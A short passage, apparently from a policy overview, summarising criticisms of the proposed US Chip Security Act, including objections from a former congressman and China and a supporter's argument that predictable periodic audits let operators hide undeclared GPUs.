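Other critics object to the policy itself. Former congressman Todd Tiahrt argues that Congress should keep chip rules out of the defense bill to avoid harming the US AI chip industry (Tiahrt 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). China's government has denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

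Some supporters of the act's aim consider it too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, which operators might be able to predict. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, wants inspections to be random or at very short notice so that operators can't move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive. Chip keys would let inspectors catch a borrowed GPU with a valid identity if its key belonged to another site's inventory, but they wouldn't stop an operator from removing an undeclared GPU before an inspection and bringing it back the next day.
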